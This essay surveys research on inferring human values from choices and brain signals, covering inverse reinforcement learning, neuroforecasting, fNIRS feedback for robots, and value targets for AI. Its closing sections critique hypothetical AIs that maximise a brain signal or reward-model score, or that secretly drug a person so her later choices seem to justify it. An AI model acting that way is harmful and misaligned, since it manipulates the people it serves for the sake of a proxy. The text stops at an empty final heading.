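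The softmax rule assumes that mistakes are random and become rarer when more is at stake, which fails for mistakes that follow a pattern. Suppose a smoker values an evening cigarette at 10 and a clear chest the next morning at 12, and divides each value by 1 + 0.5D, where D is the delay in days. Ten days before, the cigarette is worth 10/6, or 1.67, and the clear chest 12/6.5, or 1.85, so she plans not to smoke. When the evening comes, the cigarette is worth 10 and the clear chest 8, so she smokes.

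An algorithm that assumes a constant discount can't represent her change of mind. At 10% a day, it always ranks the clear chest above the cigarette and treats every cigarette as a mistake, while at 20% it always ranks the cigarette higher and treats her plans as the mistake. Given many cigarettes and few plans, it would probably infer that she doesn't mind the cough.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe several attempts to model error better. Some researchers have written this kind of discounting into their algorithms, and others have added attitudes to risk. One experimental study they cite confirmed that a wrong model of error can badly distort the inferred reward and that a more accurate one reduces the distortion. Another team tried to learn the model of error from data but met serious practical difficulties.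 Skalse and Abate think no model of human behaviour will be completely right, so the important question is how wrong it can be before the inferred values become misleading.

Research on the brain and behaviour can narrow the choice of planner. People act from habit, for instance, so repeating an action is weak evidence that they still value its result. They also tend to choose what they look at. Suppose the canteen displays the cake at eye level and the salad on the bottom shelf. When it swaps them, the woman takes cake only 40% of the time. If β is 1 and being at eye level adds a fixed amount c in favour of a dish, then

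d + c = 0.85 and d − c = −0.41

This gives a d of about 0.22 and a c of about 0.63. Without the effect of the shelf, she would take cake about 55% of the time. This assumes that the shelf affects her attention and not her welfare. If she had a bad back, avoiding the bottom shelf would be sensible, and c would be part of her values. When attention takes effort, people may also reasonably choose not to look closely at every option. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) finds that, in that case, choices may identify only some features of the decision model.

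The planner is also constrained by how much it samples before choosing. In the sampling model that Zylberberg and colleagues used, the brain adds up noisy impressions of two options until the total reaches a limit. A hasty person with a clear preference might choose the cake 70% of the time, and so would a cautious person whose preference is half as strong but whose limits are twice as far apart. The cautious person would take four times as long to decide, on average. If the brain does decide this way, decision times could therefore distinguish two explanations that choices alone could not. Neural evidence can help test whether it does.

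### Brain signals as further data

Armstrong and Mindermann use a game of poker to illustrate what looking inside a mind might add to observing choices. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds one particular pair of cards. That is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, meaning she plays on instead of folding, and two opposite motives could explain her choice. She may want Bob's money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to seduce him by letting him win and have inferred from his confidence that he has the cards.

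If we could read the algorithm in Alice's head, we could see whether it used the cards or Bob's behaviour, but only if we knew what its parts stood for. Neurons don't have labels like the ones a programmer might give a variable, such as "chance of winning". Working out what they stand for is the symbol grounding problem that Byrnes raised about innate drives.

Zhu (2026), in *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics*, works out when brain measurements can separate two models that predict the same choices. The paper is a student's, though it went through peer review, and its main result follows from a basic rule of probability:

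P(choices and signals) = P(choices) × P(signals, given those choices)

If two models assign the same probability to the choices, the first factor can't distinguish them. They can differ only in the second, so brain measurements help only if the models predict different signals for the same choices. Researchers must also decide in advance which kinds of relation between value and signal they will allow. Otherwise they could make either model fit the signals by changing the relation afterwards.

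Suppose the woman takes cake only 60% of the time when she is in a hurry, so that β × d falls from 0.85 to 0.41. Her choices alone don't show whether she likes cake less when hurried or chooses less carefully. A brain signal could distinguish these explanations if it rises with value along the same straight line in both conditions. The difference between her brain responses to cake and salad should roughly halve if her taste changed, but stay the same if she only chose less carefully.

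Zhu's example is smoking. In one economic theory, a smoker follows a consistent plan that accounts for future addiction. In another, cues trigger her to smoke against her long-term interests. Zhu argues that both theories can predict the same pattern of smoking, the same response to expected price rises and the same stated wish to quit, but imply different prediction errors. Dopamine signals could in principle distinguish the two theories, but Zhu admits that existing studies of adolescents don't meet the conditions, partly because they mostly measure responses to pictures and other cues instead of decisions to buy. The result also doesn't indicate how large or precise a study would have to be.

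### What a signal needs before it can fix a value

Now suppose that a scanner records a response 1.7 units higher for cake than for salad. If the signal is related to value by

signal = a + b × value

then b × d = 1.7, while the woman's choices still imply that β × d = 0.85. The researcher has gained an equation but also an unknown, b, which is how much the signal changes for each unit of value. Dividing one equation by the other shows that b is twice β, but each row of the original table remains possible:

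| β | d | b |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 8.5 | 0.2 |
| −1 | −0.85 | −2 |

If the researcher assumes that the signal rises with value, b must be positive, which rules out the last row. She then knows that the woman values the cake more. If she also assumes that the relationship is linear, she can compare differences in value. For example, if the response to fruit fell halfway between the other two responses, she could infer that its value was halfway between the other two values. Even with both assumptions, she can't distinguish 0.85 from 8.5 unless she knows b or fixes the scale by convention, as Zhu's model does.

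She could try to find b by measuring responses to things whose value she already knows, but she would usually know those values from choices. *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility* reports that dopamine responses followed the slope of a utility curve, which is how much each extra drop of reward adds to utility. The researchers had derived the curve from choices between gambles. The match is good evidence that dopamine and choice are related, but the scale of value came from the choices.

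In *Dopamine, Reward Prediction Error, and Economics*, the economists Caplin and Dean (2008) set out formal conditions, or axioms, that a signal must meet to count as a reward prediction error. Researchers can test these conditions without first deciding what each reward is worth. For example, a fully expected prize leaves no error, so every fully expected prize should produce the same response. And if one prize produces a larger response than another after one gamble, it should do so after any other gamble that could have paid out either prize.

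Human brain activity has passed tests of this kind. In *Measuring beliefs and rewards*, activity in the nucleus accumbens met the conditions, with some evidence for separate signals for good and bad surprises. *Testing the reward prediction error hypothesis with an axiomatic model* reports the same for the striatum, the medial prefrontal cortex, the amygdala and the posterior cingulate cortex. These results strengthen the case for using such signals to compare models of decision-making, but they don't rule out a reversed scale. If every reward and value in the temporal-difference formula changes sign, the error changes sign too, so a signal that rises with the prediction error for one reward function falls with the error for its opposite, and the same recordings fit both descriptions.

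### What shared biology makes reasonable

Everyone who studies the brain starts with assumptions, and some are easy to defend. One is that water is good for a thirsty animal and sugar for a hungry one. Anyone who assumed instead that thirsty animals hate water and always choose badly would have to explain how they survive. Dopamine neurons respond strongly to unexpected water and sugar, and people's brains have much the same parts as those of other mammals. It is therefore reasonable to infer that a signal which rises for water and sugar also rises for cake in people.

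This answers the problem of opposites well for basic needs, but less convincingly for a cigarette. A signal might rise because a smoker wants the cigarette, whether or not she enjoys it or approves of it, so someone who assumes that the signal rises with "value" has to decide whether "value" means wanting, enjoying or approving. Shared biology also does little to fix the scale. The size of a scanner response depends partly on a person's blood vessels, so if one person's response is twice as large as another's, it doesn't mean that the first person values the cake twice as much.

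Evolution might also offer evidence about how people plan. Some researchers explain biases as sensible ways to save mental effort in the environments where humans evolved, and this could help an observer decide which planners are likely. Armstrong and Mindermann think using evolution this way would be extremely difficult in practice. They also object that it assumes people's goals roughly match what evolution selects for, which is plainly false of people who use contraception.

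### Human error in recent value-learning methods

Some recent work still uses the simplest assumptions. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) uses simulated human demonstrators, whose errors are random in the softmax sense, to test a robot that asks for explanations. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) try to learn how much weight people give to different values. They describe inverse reinforcement learning as assuming that the observed expert acts optimally, and they evaluate their method in simulations of firefighting and of choosing routes through Shanghai.

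Other methods allow for the possibility that apparent errors are not errors. A doctor's prescription may seem wrong in the records because nobody wrote down how ill the patient looked. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) calculates the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make an expert's actions look optimal. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the usual assumption that the way people choose stays the same, which matters for someone who is still discovering which dishes she likes.

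*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) has the closest link to research on human planning. Standard algorithms assume that people add up rewards over the whole future. Experiments suggest that people look only a few steps ahead, and fewer under time pressure, and that a large loss can make them stop considering a line of action. Its program therefore learns one reward function and several planners that look different distances ahead, then estimates how much weight each planner has in each situation.

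They tested it on 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 overtaking on a simulated highway. On new episodes, it predicted the next action correctly 65% of the time in the first task and 72% in the second, compared with 55% and 63% for the standard method. But a program that imitated people without inferring any rewards reached 69% and 79%. Accurate predictions are therefore weak evidence that an algorithm has found the right values.

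The inferred rewards changed much less than the predictions did. The new method's rewards correlated with the standard method's at about 0.75 in the first task and 0.86 in the second, roughly as closely as repeated runs of a single method agreed with each other. In the road task, the inferred reward favoured stepping forward in all ten types of situation compared, although participants waited more often than they stepped in six of them. Their expectations about what would happen next could explain the waiting without assuming that they enjoyed standing still. Attributing the waiting to planning rather than reward is sensible, but it depends on the researchers' assumptions about planning as well as on the data.

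All these methods infer values from real or simulated behaviour, not from brain recordings. Kim and colleagues suggest testing their estimates of foresight in future by recording activity in the vmPFC and the hippocampus, and by putting participants under time pressure. If participants looked less far ahead under pressure, and their brain activity changed as the model predicted, researchers would have better grounds for attributing a reckless crossing to short foresight rather than a taste for danger.

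## Reading preferences from brain signals

Kim and colleagues would use brain recordings to explain choices people have already made. A more direct use would be to read a preference from the brain before the person chooses. An economist could then estimate demand for a product that isn't yet on sale, and engineers could train a robot without constantly asking its owner for feedback.

### Predicting choices from passive viewing

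Smith, Bernheim and colleagues (2013), in *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices*, scanned hungry people while they looked at pictures of 100 snacks. Each picture appeared three times, for just under three seconds. The participants knew they would have to eat some of one snack at the end, but not that they would choose between snacks. After leaving the scanner, 17 of them each made 50 choices between two snacks. Each snack appeared in only one choice, so a model could not predict a choice from the person's earlier choice of the same snack.

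The researchers used the choice formula from earlier, with brain responses in place of values:

P(choose snack 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(c + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …)))

Each d is the difference between the responses to the two snacks in one of about 45,000 tiny cubes of the brain. The researchers fitted the constant c and the weights w to 48 of a person's 50 choices, then used the model to predict the other two. They repeated this until they had predicted all 50.

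For just over half the participants, the model was right 68.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When its predicted chance of a choice rose by 10 percentage points, people made that choice about 8 points more often. For the other participants, accuracy was below 60% and not significantly better than guessing. If the method worked for nine people, the average accuracy across all 17 was at most about 64%.

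The method worked better for group averages, where some of the noise in individual scans cancels out. A model fitted to one group also predicted another group's average valuations of new snacks with moderate success.

Accuracy fell when Smith and colleagues used only the ventral striatum and vmPFC, the regions most often linked to value. They point out that attention and arousal also vary with value, so many other regions carry useful information. Including these regions helps prediction but makes the model harder to trust in new situations. If a woman pays more attention to snacks she likes, the model may learn to treat attention as a sign of liking. It might then predict that she wants a mouldy sandwich because she stared at it. In *Appearance Matters* (2012), Van der Laan, De Ridder and colleagues predicted choices between food packages with up to 61.2% accuracy, and the predictive regions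 included one involved in vision.

### Forecasting what larger groups will choose

Neuroforecasting uses the brain responses of a small group to predict the behaviour of a much larger one. Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson (2017), in *When Brain Beats Behavior*, scanned 30 people as they decided whether to give money to 36 documentary films on Kickstarter, a website where the public funds projects. One randomly selected decision counted for real. Weeks later, 18 of the films had reached their funding targets and 18 had not. The researchers tried to predict both the participants' own decisions and the outcomes on Kickstarter:

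| Data used | Participants' own decisions | Outcomes on Kickstarter |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings (plus participants' decisions, for Kickstarter) | 86.4% | 52.9% |
| Activity in selected brain regions | 57.8% | 59.1% |
| Both | 85.7% | 56.5% |
| Activity across the whole brain | 58.7% | 67% |

Guessing would be right half the time in both columns. Participants' ratings predicted their own decisions far better than their brain activity did, and adding brain data to the ratings did not help. Participants gave the ratings after deciding and may have adjusted them to match, but the gap is very large. The ratings and decisions were almost useless for predicting which projects succeeded on Kickstarter, while activity in the nucleus accumbens was associated with success.

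A second study with 32 people and 36 other films gave similar results, with 61.1% accuracy from activity in brain regions and 55.8% from behaviour. But always predicting failure would also have scored 61.1%, because 22 of the films missed their targets. A regression gave better evidence, as accumbens activity was again associated with success.

Cheaper clues than brain scans might also have predicted which films succeeded. In the first study, 83% of the films advertised with a picture of a face succeeded, compared with 50% of those with text and 17% of those with a place. The three kinds of picture were equally common, so someone who predicted success for faces and failure for places, and guessed at random for text, would have been right about 72% of the time. Nobody knew this rule in advance, and the researchers controlled for the type of picture in their regressions. Still, a company deciding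 whether to pay for scans should compare them with clues like this as well as with the opinions of 30 people.

Genevsky, Tong and Knutson (2025), in *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice*, try to explain how brain activity could forecast a market better than choices do. They divide the utility of an option into two parts:

U = V(shared) + V(individual)

Genevsky and colleagues think the nucleus accumbens reflects an early emotional reaction that people largely share, and the medial prefrontal cortex then adds more personal considerations. Suppose everyone finds film A 1 point more exciting than film B, but the students in the scanner also have a special interest in B's subject, worth 2 points. The students will choose B, while the public will mostly choose A. A signal that followed only the shared excitement would correctly forecast the public's choice.

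To test this, they took existing scans of 32 people considering Kickstarter films and 33 people watching online videos. They recruited 2,956 people online to judge the same films and 992 to judge the same videos. Activity in the two brain regions explained 25% of the variation in the films' popularity and 22% of the variation in the videos'. The scanned participants' own choices explained 10% for the films and 0.5% for the videos. For the films, these choices significantly predicted only the choices of the quarter of online participants who most resembled the scanned group in age, education and similar respects. Accumbens activity predicted the choices of the most and least similar quarters about equally well. In both experiments, people's responses to the same item were also more alike in the accumbens than in the medial prefrontal cortex.

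These results support the explanation, but they come from old scans and only 36 films and 32 videos. The online participants were also a poor substitute for a real market, since their preferences correlated only 0.12 with the films' actual success and 0.24 with the videos'. The researchers also learned what nearly 3,000 people preferred by asking them, so neuroforecasting would be most useful where a company or government can't question a large or representative sample.

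### Decoding value from recorded neurons

Electrodes give a clearer signal than a scanner. In *Using economic value signals from primate prefrontal cortex in neuro-engineering applications*, Rouse, Lupkin and McGinty (2025) ask whether a brain–machine interface, a device controlled by neural activity, could use value signals. Existing interfaces mostly decode intended movements, for example to move a robotic arm. An interface that decoded value might identify which drink a paralysed man wanted and then compute the movements needed to fetch it.

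Rouse and colleagues used earlier recordings from the orbitofrontal cortex of two monkeys, made in 23 sessions with about 28 neurons per session. On every trial, a monkey looked at two symbols that each stood for one to five drops of juice and chose between them. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a neural network to predict the monkey's choice, with a reward of 1 for each correct prediction. The network's average accuracy was over 70%, using activity from just before the monkey saw the second symbol until 0.4 seconds afterwards.

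An observer who knew the rewards might have predicted the choices as well as the network did without any recordings, because the monkeys almost always took the larger reward when the difference was two drops or more. If every combination of rewards were equally common, the difference would be that large in 48% of trials, and guessing on the rest would bring the observer's accuracy to about 74%. The network also beat chance when the two rewards were equal. This result is more interesting because the recordings in those trials carried information about the monkey's choice that the juice amounts could not provide.

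In a further simulation, the network had to produce a sequence of actions assigned to the option the monkey had chosen, and it again did better than chance. A version that forecast the coming neural activity could predict choices about 0.3 seconds earlier, but only if the researchers also gave it information about which symbols were on the screen. The simulations were run on a computer after the experiment, so no monkey ever used the device. The network's success doesn't settle the common-currency dispute, because a signal of relative preference would also predict choices.

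### Brain signals as feedback for AI

Engineers have also tried using brain signals to train AI systems. The most common signal is the error-related potential, a brief change in voltage when a person notices a mistake, which researchers record through electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG). *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (Santaniello, Russell and colleagues, 2025) describes how other groups have used these signals to correct robots and to make reinforcement learning more efficient. The tasks included mazes and simulated robots, and the signal usually supplemented or replaced a reward that came only rarely.

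An error-related potential contains little information. If a robot brings a woman tea, the signal can show that she noticed something wrong, but not whether she wanted coffee, a different cup or no drink at all. EEG signals are also brief, and movement easily disturbs them.

Santaniello's group at Tufts University uses functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) instead. A headband shines infrared light into the front of the head and measures changes in blood oxygen. fNIRS tolerates movement better than EEG and locates activity more precisely, but the response takes five to seven seconds. In the group's first report, *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance* (Santaniello, Sassaroli and colleagues, June 2025), 25 participants watched or controlled a simulated robot arm, a lunar lander and the game *Flappy Bird*. The program was designed to start performing badly at times while participants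 watched. The group used a small neural network to classify how well the robot or game character was doing from the fNIRS signals. It scored 76.7% with two levels of performance and 72.2% with three.

In November 2025 the group published a fuller analysis, apparently of the same people. It used the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and falls with both false alarms and missed cases. The average was 0.67 for two levels and 0.46 for three. The results for people watching the robot show what happened when the classifier met someone new:

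| Whose signals the classifier had to read | Two levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|
| People who also supplied training data | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| A new person | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| A new person, after training on a fifth of that person's data | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Random guessing | 0.50 | 0.33 |

The classifier did best on new people when they were watching the robot, and in several other conditions it scored below chance. Even the results in the first row may be inflated. The group divided each recording into windows of five to seven seconds, starting a new one every second or two, so neighbouring windows shared most of their data. If some of these neighbours were split between the training and test data, the test was easier than it looks.

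Neither 2025 paper used the signals to train an AI system. Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026), in *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, took that step in July 2026, with recordings from 21 people. A simulated robot arm had to find a black cube, pick it up and place it. During its training, the researchers gave it the recorded actions, along with the classifier's verdict on each one. They used the verdict to change one of three quantities in the learning algorithm:

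new number = β × (old number + confidence × typical number for that verdict)

Here β sets the strength of the feedback. Suppose the algorithm assigns an action a value of 0.4, and the classifier's confidence that the action was good is 70%. If good actions typically have a value of 0.5 and β is 1, the action's new value is 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.75.

Changing the estimated values of actions in this way made the robot succeed sooner than it did with the same recordings but no brain signals. Having the robot study some experiences more often, based on the verdicts, helped a little, and adding the verdicts to the reward made little or no difference. The signals helped only early in training, and stopped helping once the robot succeeded on much more than a fifth of its attempts. The improvement shrank when the researchers deliberately corrupted the verdicts, so it probably depended on what the classifier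 had decoded.

However, the classifier had learned to detect whether the robot was acting well by the standard of programs that could already do the task, not whether the person approved. Santaniello and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the two match. This assumption is reasonable for picking up a cube, but the brain signals add little in that case because the researchers needed a good program before they could label the data. To train a classifier on something only the participant knows, such as where she wants the cube, they would probably have to ask her.

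The signal may also reflect something other than approval. A robot that suddenly throws a block is surprising and draws attention, and someone steering it badly has to work harder. Some participants described watching the lander and *Flappy Bird* as boring. A classifier could use any of these differences to detect failure, and might then label a pleasant surprise as a mistake or boredom as satisfaction.

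### A proposal to train large models on brain data

*A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Donoso, 2026) proposes using brain data to train foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Donoso argues that writing and speech contain only part of what happens in the brain. Brain scans might supply some of the rest. Because scans are scarce and expensive, he would save them for the most valuable steps in training. "Reinforcement learning from human brain" would supplement people's ratings with neural signals, and "chain of thought from human brain" would use those signals to help a model learn step-by-step reasoning.

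The proposal is theoretical. Donoso works at a neurotechnology company, so he may have a commercial interest in the idea. He is right that the brain contains more than people say, but a scanner captures only a blurred part of what they leave out, and adding that part may not improve a model. The Kickstarter experiment was a small test of his idea, with mixed results. Adding brain data to the ratings did not improve predictions of a participant's own decision, but it did help forecast what other people would fund. The first result matters more to a chatbot company that wants to please the individual user.

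### How much a scan adds to an answer

The accuracies in that experiment can be converted into bits, where one bit settles a question with two equally likely answers. If a method is right with probability a and both kinds of mistake are equally common, each reading provides

information = 1 + a log₂ a + (1 − a) log₂ (1 − a)

A participant's ratings of a film predict her decision with 86.4% accuracy, which amounts to about 0.43 bits of information. Her brain activity predicts it with 57.8% accuracy, or about 0.018 bits, so it would take roughly 24 independent readings of brain activity to match the ratings. If ratings given before the decision had been only 75% accurate, matching them would still take about 11 readings.

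Repeated scans of the same person are not fully independent, however. Researchers describe the consistency of a measure by its test–retest reliability, which is the correlation between two measurements of the same people at different times. If one reading has a reliability of ρ and the errors are independent, the average of k readings has a reliability of

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

If a single reading has a reliability (ρ) of 0.4, averaging three would raise it to 0.67 and averaging ten would raise it to 0.87. But averaging can't remove a passing craving that affects every reading, so researchers would have to spread the scans over several days. The snack, Kickstarter and fNIRS experiments each measured people in a single session, so their accuracies don't show whether the same model would work a week later.

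Scanning is also slow. Smith and colleagues needed 11 seconds for each viewing of a snack, or 55 minutes for all 300 viewings, whereas answering 50 questions about snacks would take a few minutes. They paid each participant $100 and had to discard the data from eight of the original 35, who moved their heads too much. Even Genevsky, who thinks small samples can be good value, told Dolan that brain imaging is "not a silver bullet" and that his findings apply mainly to decisions involving emotion (*Neuroforecasting*, 2025).

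Asking people what they prefer has weaknesses too. Smith and colleagues note that when questions are hypothetical, people overstate what they would pay and lean toward options that seem virtuous. A brain model fitted to real choices might avoid this bias, but researchers can also correct it by comparing people's answers with their real choices. Smith and colleagues did not test whether brain data improved on what people could have told them.

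There is more reason to use brain signals with people who can't speak or move. But they may also be the hardest to help, because a decoder usually needs examples of a person's own choices or answers before it works well on that person. Some people might have supplied these examples before they lost the ability to communicate, or might still supply a few by blinking. For anyone else, engineers would have to rely on data from other people, which worked poorly in the fNIRS experiments.

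### Mental privacy

A person who is asked a question can refuse to answer or think before answering. Smith and colleagues' participants agreed to a scan but did not know it would be used to predict their choices. An employer or advertiser with a similar method could discover a preference someone had decided to keep private, or mistake a passing reaction for a preference.

For now, people have some protection because decoders work poorly. A decoder needs a person who cooperates and keeps still, and often an hour of that person's data. Engineers are trying to remove these limits. A decoder that worked on strangers without calibration would be more useful to disabled people, but it would also be more dangerous if an advertiser used it.

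Consent is also difficult because recordings last. Donoso expects future discoveries to reveal new signals in brain data that researchers have already collected, which he counts as an advantage of his plan. But it also means people who share a recording today can't know what it will later reveal about them. The Tufts group released its recordings publicly without names, and let participants withhold theirs. A commercial device could protect privacy further by deleting the recording and keeping only the decoded preference. But if the decoder later proved wrong about someone, nobody could check the recording to find out why.

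## What brain evidence can and cannot justify

A perfect decoder would give an AI accurate information about what a person wants, enjoys and expects, but its designers would still have to decide which of these the AI should serve. *Neuroscience and Alignment*, a 2024 post on an AI safety forum, suggests that brain research could largely settle that question too. It calls the human brain a working example of a value-aligned system and argues that researchers should therefore find the mechanisms that generate human values and build them into AI. In a comment, the author sums up the claim as "neuroscience turns value alignment into a technical problem".

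### The step from fact to value

The argument needs at least five premises:

1. Some mechanisms in the brain generate human values.
2. Neuroscientists can find these mechanisms and separate them from everything else the brain does.
3. Engineers can build equivalent mechanisms into an AI.
4. An AI with those mechanisms would have the values that people have.
5. An AI should promote the values that people have.

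The first premise is hard to deny. The author supports the third by arguing that brains and artificial networks work for similar reasons. Readers of the post mostly disputed the second and fourth premises.

One reader objected that nobody can find the brain's values by inspecting its neurons alone, because researchers must first decide what counts as a value. Suppose a circuit makes a man warm to people who share his accent. The circuit might be part of human morality or a bias that interferes with it, and a wiring diagram would not show which. The author replied that researchers can start from the concept and look for the matching circuits. That is reasonable, but they would need to do some philosophy first.

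The paper also covers the case where values cannot be separated from the rest of the brain. An AI trained on human feedback would then lack something that human morality requires, because it simulates much less than a whole brain. Only a digital copy of a brain would be aligned, and making one would take even more neuroscience. This conclusion is too strong, because an AI might reach human moral judgements by a different route, just as a pocket calculator adds correctly without simulating a person doing sums.

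Another reader compared the brain's moral reasoning to a puddle that fits its hole perfectly. The fit depends on the hole, which here includes other people's reactions and the brain's limited size. The same algorithms might no longer produce the same values in a brain 357 times larger. The author answers that most people would hardly lose their reluctance to kill their friends and family, and that finding which conditions keep values stable is still a technical problem. The author is right about that, but the answer defends only the fourth premise.

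No experiment could establish that an AI should have the values found in human brains. Suppose neuroscientists had fully mapped human values and found that people care about strangers, but care ten times as much about members of their own group. One designer might copy that ratio because it is human, while another might have her AI treat everyone equally because she considers the ratio a prejudice. They could disagree in this way even if they agreed on every fact about the brain. Google DeepMind (2020) also holds that technical work alone cannot settle which values an AI should have. There may be good moral reasons, such as respect for people's freedom, to build an AI that respects what people value. But those reasons also affect which of people's values the AI should promote, so designers have to consider them too.

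### Four possible targets

Butlin (2021), in *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, points out that people value things in many different ways, and that an AI could learn any of them. As a minimum test, he proposes that a set of someone's values is a good target only if a life that scored highly by those values would be good for that person. He judges whether a life is good using a list of things philosophers have thought worth having, including pleasure, friendship, virtue, knowledge and achievement. He is also wary of any target that would favour life in Robert Nozick's Experience Machine, an imaginary device that supplies wonderful but unreal experiences.

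Three cases help to compare the targets: a smoker who barely enjoys cigarettes and wants to quit, a drug that keeps the striatum as active as possible, and an engineer who resigns from a comfortable job rather than sign a false safety report. "Reflective values" here means what a person would endorse after thinking carefully with good information.

| Target | Smoker | Drug | Engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
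| Innate reward function | Smoke, unless the penalty for illness is larger | Take it, if reward is the brain signal itself | Probably keep the job |
| Liking | Quit | Take it only if it causes pleasure | Probably keep the job |
| Actual choices | Smoke | Depends on whether the person has tried it | Resign |
| Reflective values | Quit | Probably refuse it | Resign |

Butlin defines a person's reward function as the innate tendency to treat some things as good or bad for the purpose of learning. Food and some kinds of company count as good, and injury counts as bad. People have to learn to value ice cream, books and particular friends. The reward function is an attractive target for AI alignment because people learn their other values from it. A life full of reward might also be a good one, with plenty to eat, real friendships and little pain. If making progress in learning is rewarding, as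 some researchers argue, such a life would also include knowledge and skill.

Butlin then gives three reasons for doubt. First, in standard reinforcement learning the reward comes from outside the learner, but a brain has to generate its own reward signals. If the learner is a part of the brain and the signal is its reward, then stimulating the brain directly would produce a high-reward life. Second, the relation between reward and pleasure is uncertain. If they are the same thing, the Experience Machine would be highly rewarding. Third, people may not have a single reward function, because the brain seems to use several learning systems that may have different rewards.

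In *Evidentialism about Reward*, De Font-Reaulx (2026) offers an answer to the problem of brain stimulation by comparing reward signals to the signals the eye sends to the brain. The brain uses light on the retina to estimate how far away a tree is, but the estimate is about the tree, not the retina. He argues that the brain similarly uses reward signals as evidence about a hidden quantity he calls basic value, which the mind is trying to obtain. On this view, someone who takes a drug to produce reward signals is creating misleading evidence, like a person who paints a false horizon on her window.

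The temporal-difference rule can still learn basic value from such signals if they are correct on average. But suppose smoking a cigarette has a basic value of −1 and nicotine produces a signal of 2. With no later rewards, the learned value will approach 2. Smoking more cigarettes will never correct it, but reasoning might. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of someone who wants a doughnut, reads that it has 600 calories, and then wants it less.

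This explains how a person could refuse the drug without making a mistake, but it does not show that basic value is worth promoting, because De Font-Reaulx defines basic value only by its role in the mind. He imagines a man called Kurt whose mind pursues holiness. We could explain Kurt's behaviour even if nothing in the world were holy. Even if an AI measured Kurt's basic value perfectly, its designers would still have to decide whether to help him pursue holiness.

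Judging by liking gives the right answer about this smoker but the wrong one about the engineer, who resigns despite expecting to be less comfortable. Judging by actual choices has the opposite result, and a powerful AI can easily change those choices. If it secretly gave the drug to someone who would have refused it, she might then choose it every day, and her choices would seem to justify what the AI had done.

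Reflective values do best in all three cases, though this is partly because readers judge the cases by reflecting on them. After long thought, a man might decide to fast until he ruins his health because he believes his faith requires it. An AI that served his reflective values would help him, although the result might fail Butlin's test. Even in the engineer's case, welfare and values may conflict if he is unemployed for years after resigning. An AI that aimed at his welfare might try to talk him out of resigning, while one that aimed at his values would help him write the resignation letter. A brain scan could show how distressed he was, but it could not show which of these AIs he should have.

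Reflective values are also the hardest to observe, since few people have thought through everything they care about. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) proposes that an AI should infer values from other values as well as from behaviour. If the smoker values her grandchildren's health and believes that smoke harms it, the AI could infer that she would want a smoke-free house, even if she had never said so. This would let the AI learn more from a small sample. But the inference could be wrong if she also cared about making guests who smoke feel welcome.

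In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) doubt that an AI should aim to satisfy preferences at all. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, that preferences change with context, and that a reward function may not capture even one person's values. They propose that each AI instead follow standards that suit its social role, such as those of a good assistant. Everyone with a stake in the AI would negotiate these standards. A shop's ordering assistant might then send the smoker the cigarettes she asks for, while a coaching program she had joined to quit smoking would try to dissuade her, and neither would need a complete account of her values.

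Standards of this kind seem more practical than a single target, especially for AI systems with limited jobs. But someone still has to decide who negotiates them and what happens when the negotiators disagree. A tobacco company would want a say in how the ordering assistant behaved. Research on craving could help the negotiators, for example by showing that pictures of cigarettes make it harder to quit, but it could not determine how much weight the company's interests deserve.

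### Why not to maximise a brain signal

An AI that measured striatal activity could easily end up trying to increase it. Zhu warns that such a system might push people toward things that are rewarding now but bad for them later. It would give the smoker more cigarettes and more pictures of them. The same problem arises with an app that maximises the time people spend on it, or a chatbot that maximises the score from its reward model. Each of these measures is a proxy for the user's good, and the designer needs an argument that the proxy is good enough.

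The economist Douglas Bernheim, who later worked on the snack-scanning experiment, also rejects relying on a brain signal that tracks pleasure instead of craving. In *On the Potential of Neuroeconomics* (2008), he imagines a malevolent authority that secretly connects everyone to machines that reproduce the brain activity of a happy and satisfying life, while it exploits them. He expects almost everyone to find this abhorrent, because people also want freedom and a firm grasp of reality.

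Bernheim lists five practical difficulties that would remain even for someone who accepted the machines. Researchers would have to identify the regions whose activity matters for welfare, make sure they had missed none, and remove the activity in those regions that reflected something else. They would then have to combine the remaining signals across regions and over time.

To add up well-being scores over time, a researcher has to know what the brain signal behind them means. Suppose a scanner gives the smoker's overall well-being as 6 if she smokes tonight and 3 tomorrow, when she will have a cough. If she goes for a walk instead, it gives 5 on both days. The totals are 9 for smoking and 10 for walking. But tonight's 6 might be an 8 from which her brain has already subtracted 2 for tomorrow's cough. If that subtraction is only a prediction, the smoking total counts the cough twice, and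 the correct totals are 11 for smoking and 10 for walking. If it reflects dread, which is unpleasant in itself, the original totals are right.

Bernheim also argues that neural measures of welfare can't be independent of the older measures, choice and self-report. Researchers call a pattern of brain activity pleasurable only because people choose things that produce it or report pleasure when it occurs. If a scan later matches someone's report of happiness, the match shows that the two measures have something in common, but that might not be the person's welfare.

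### Whether economists need the brain

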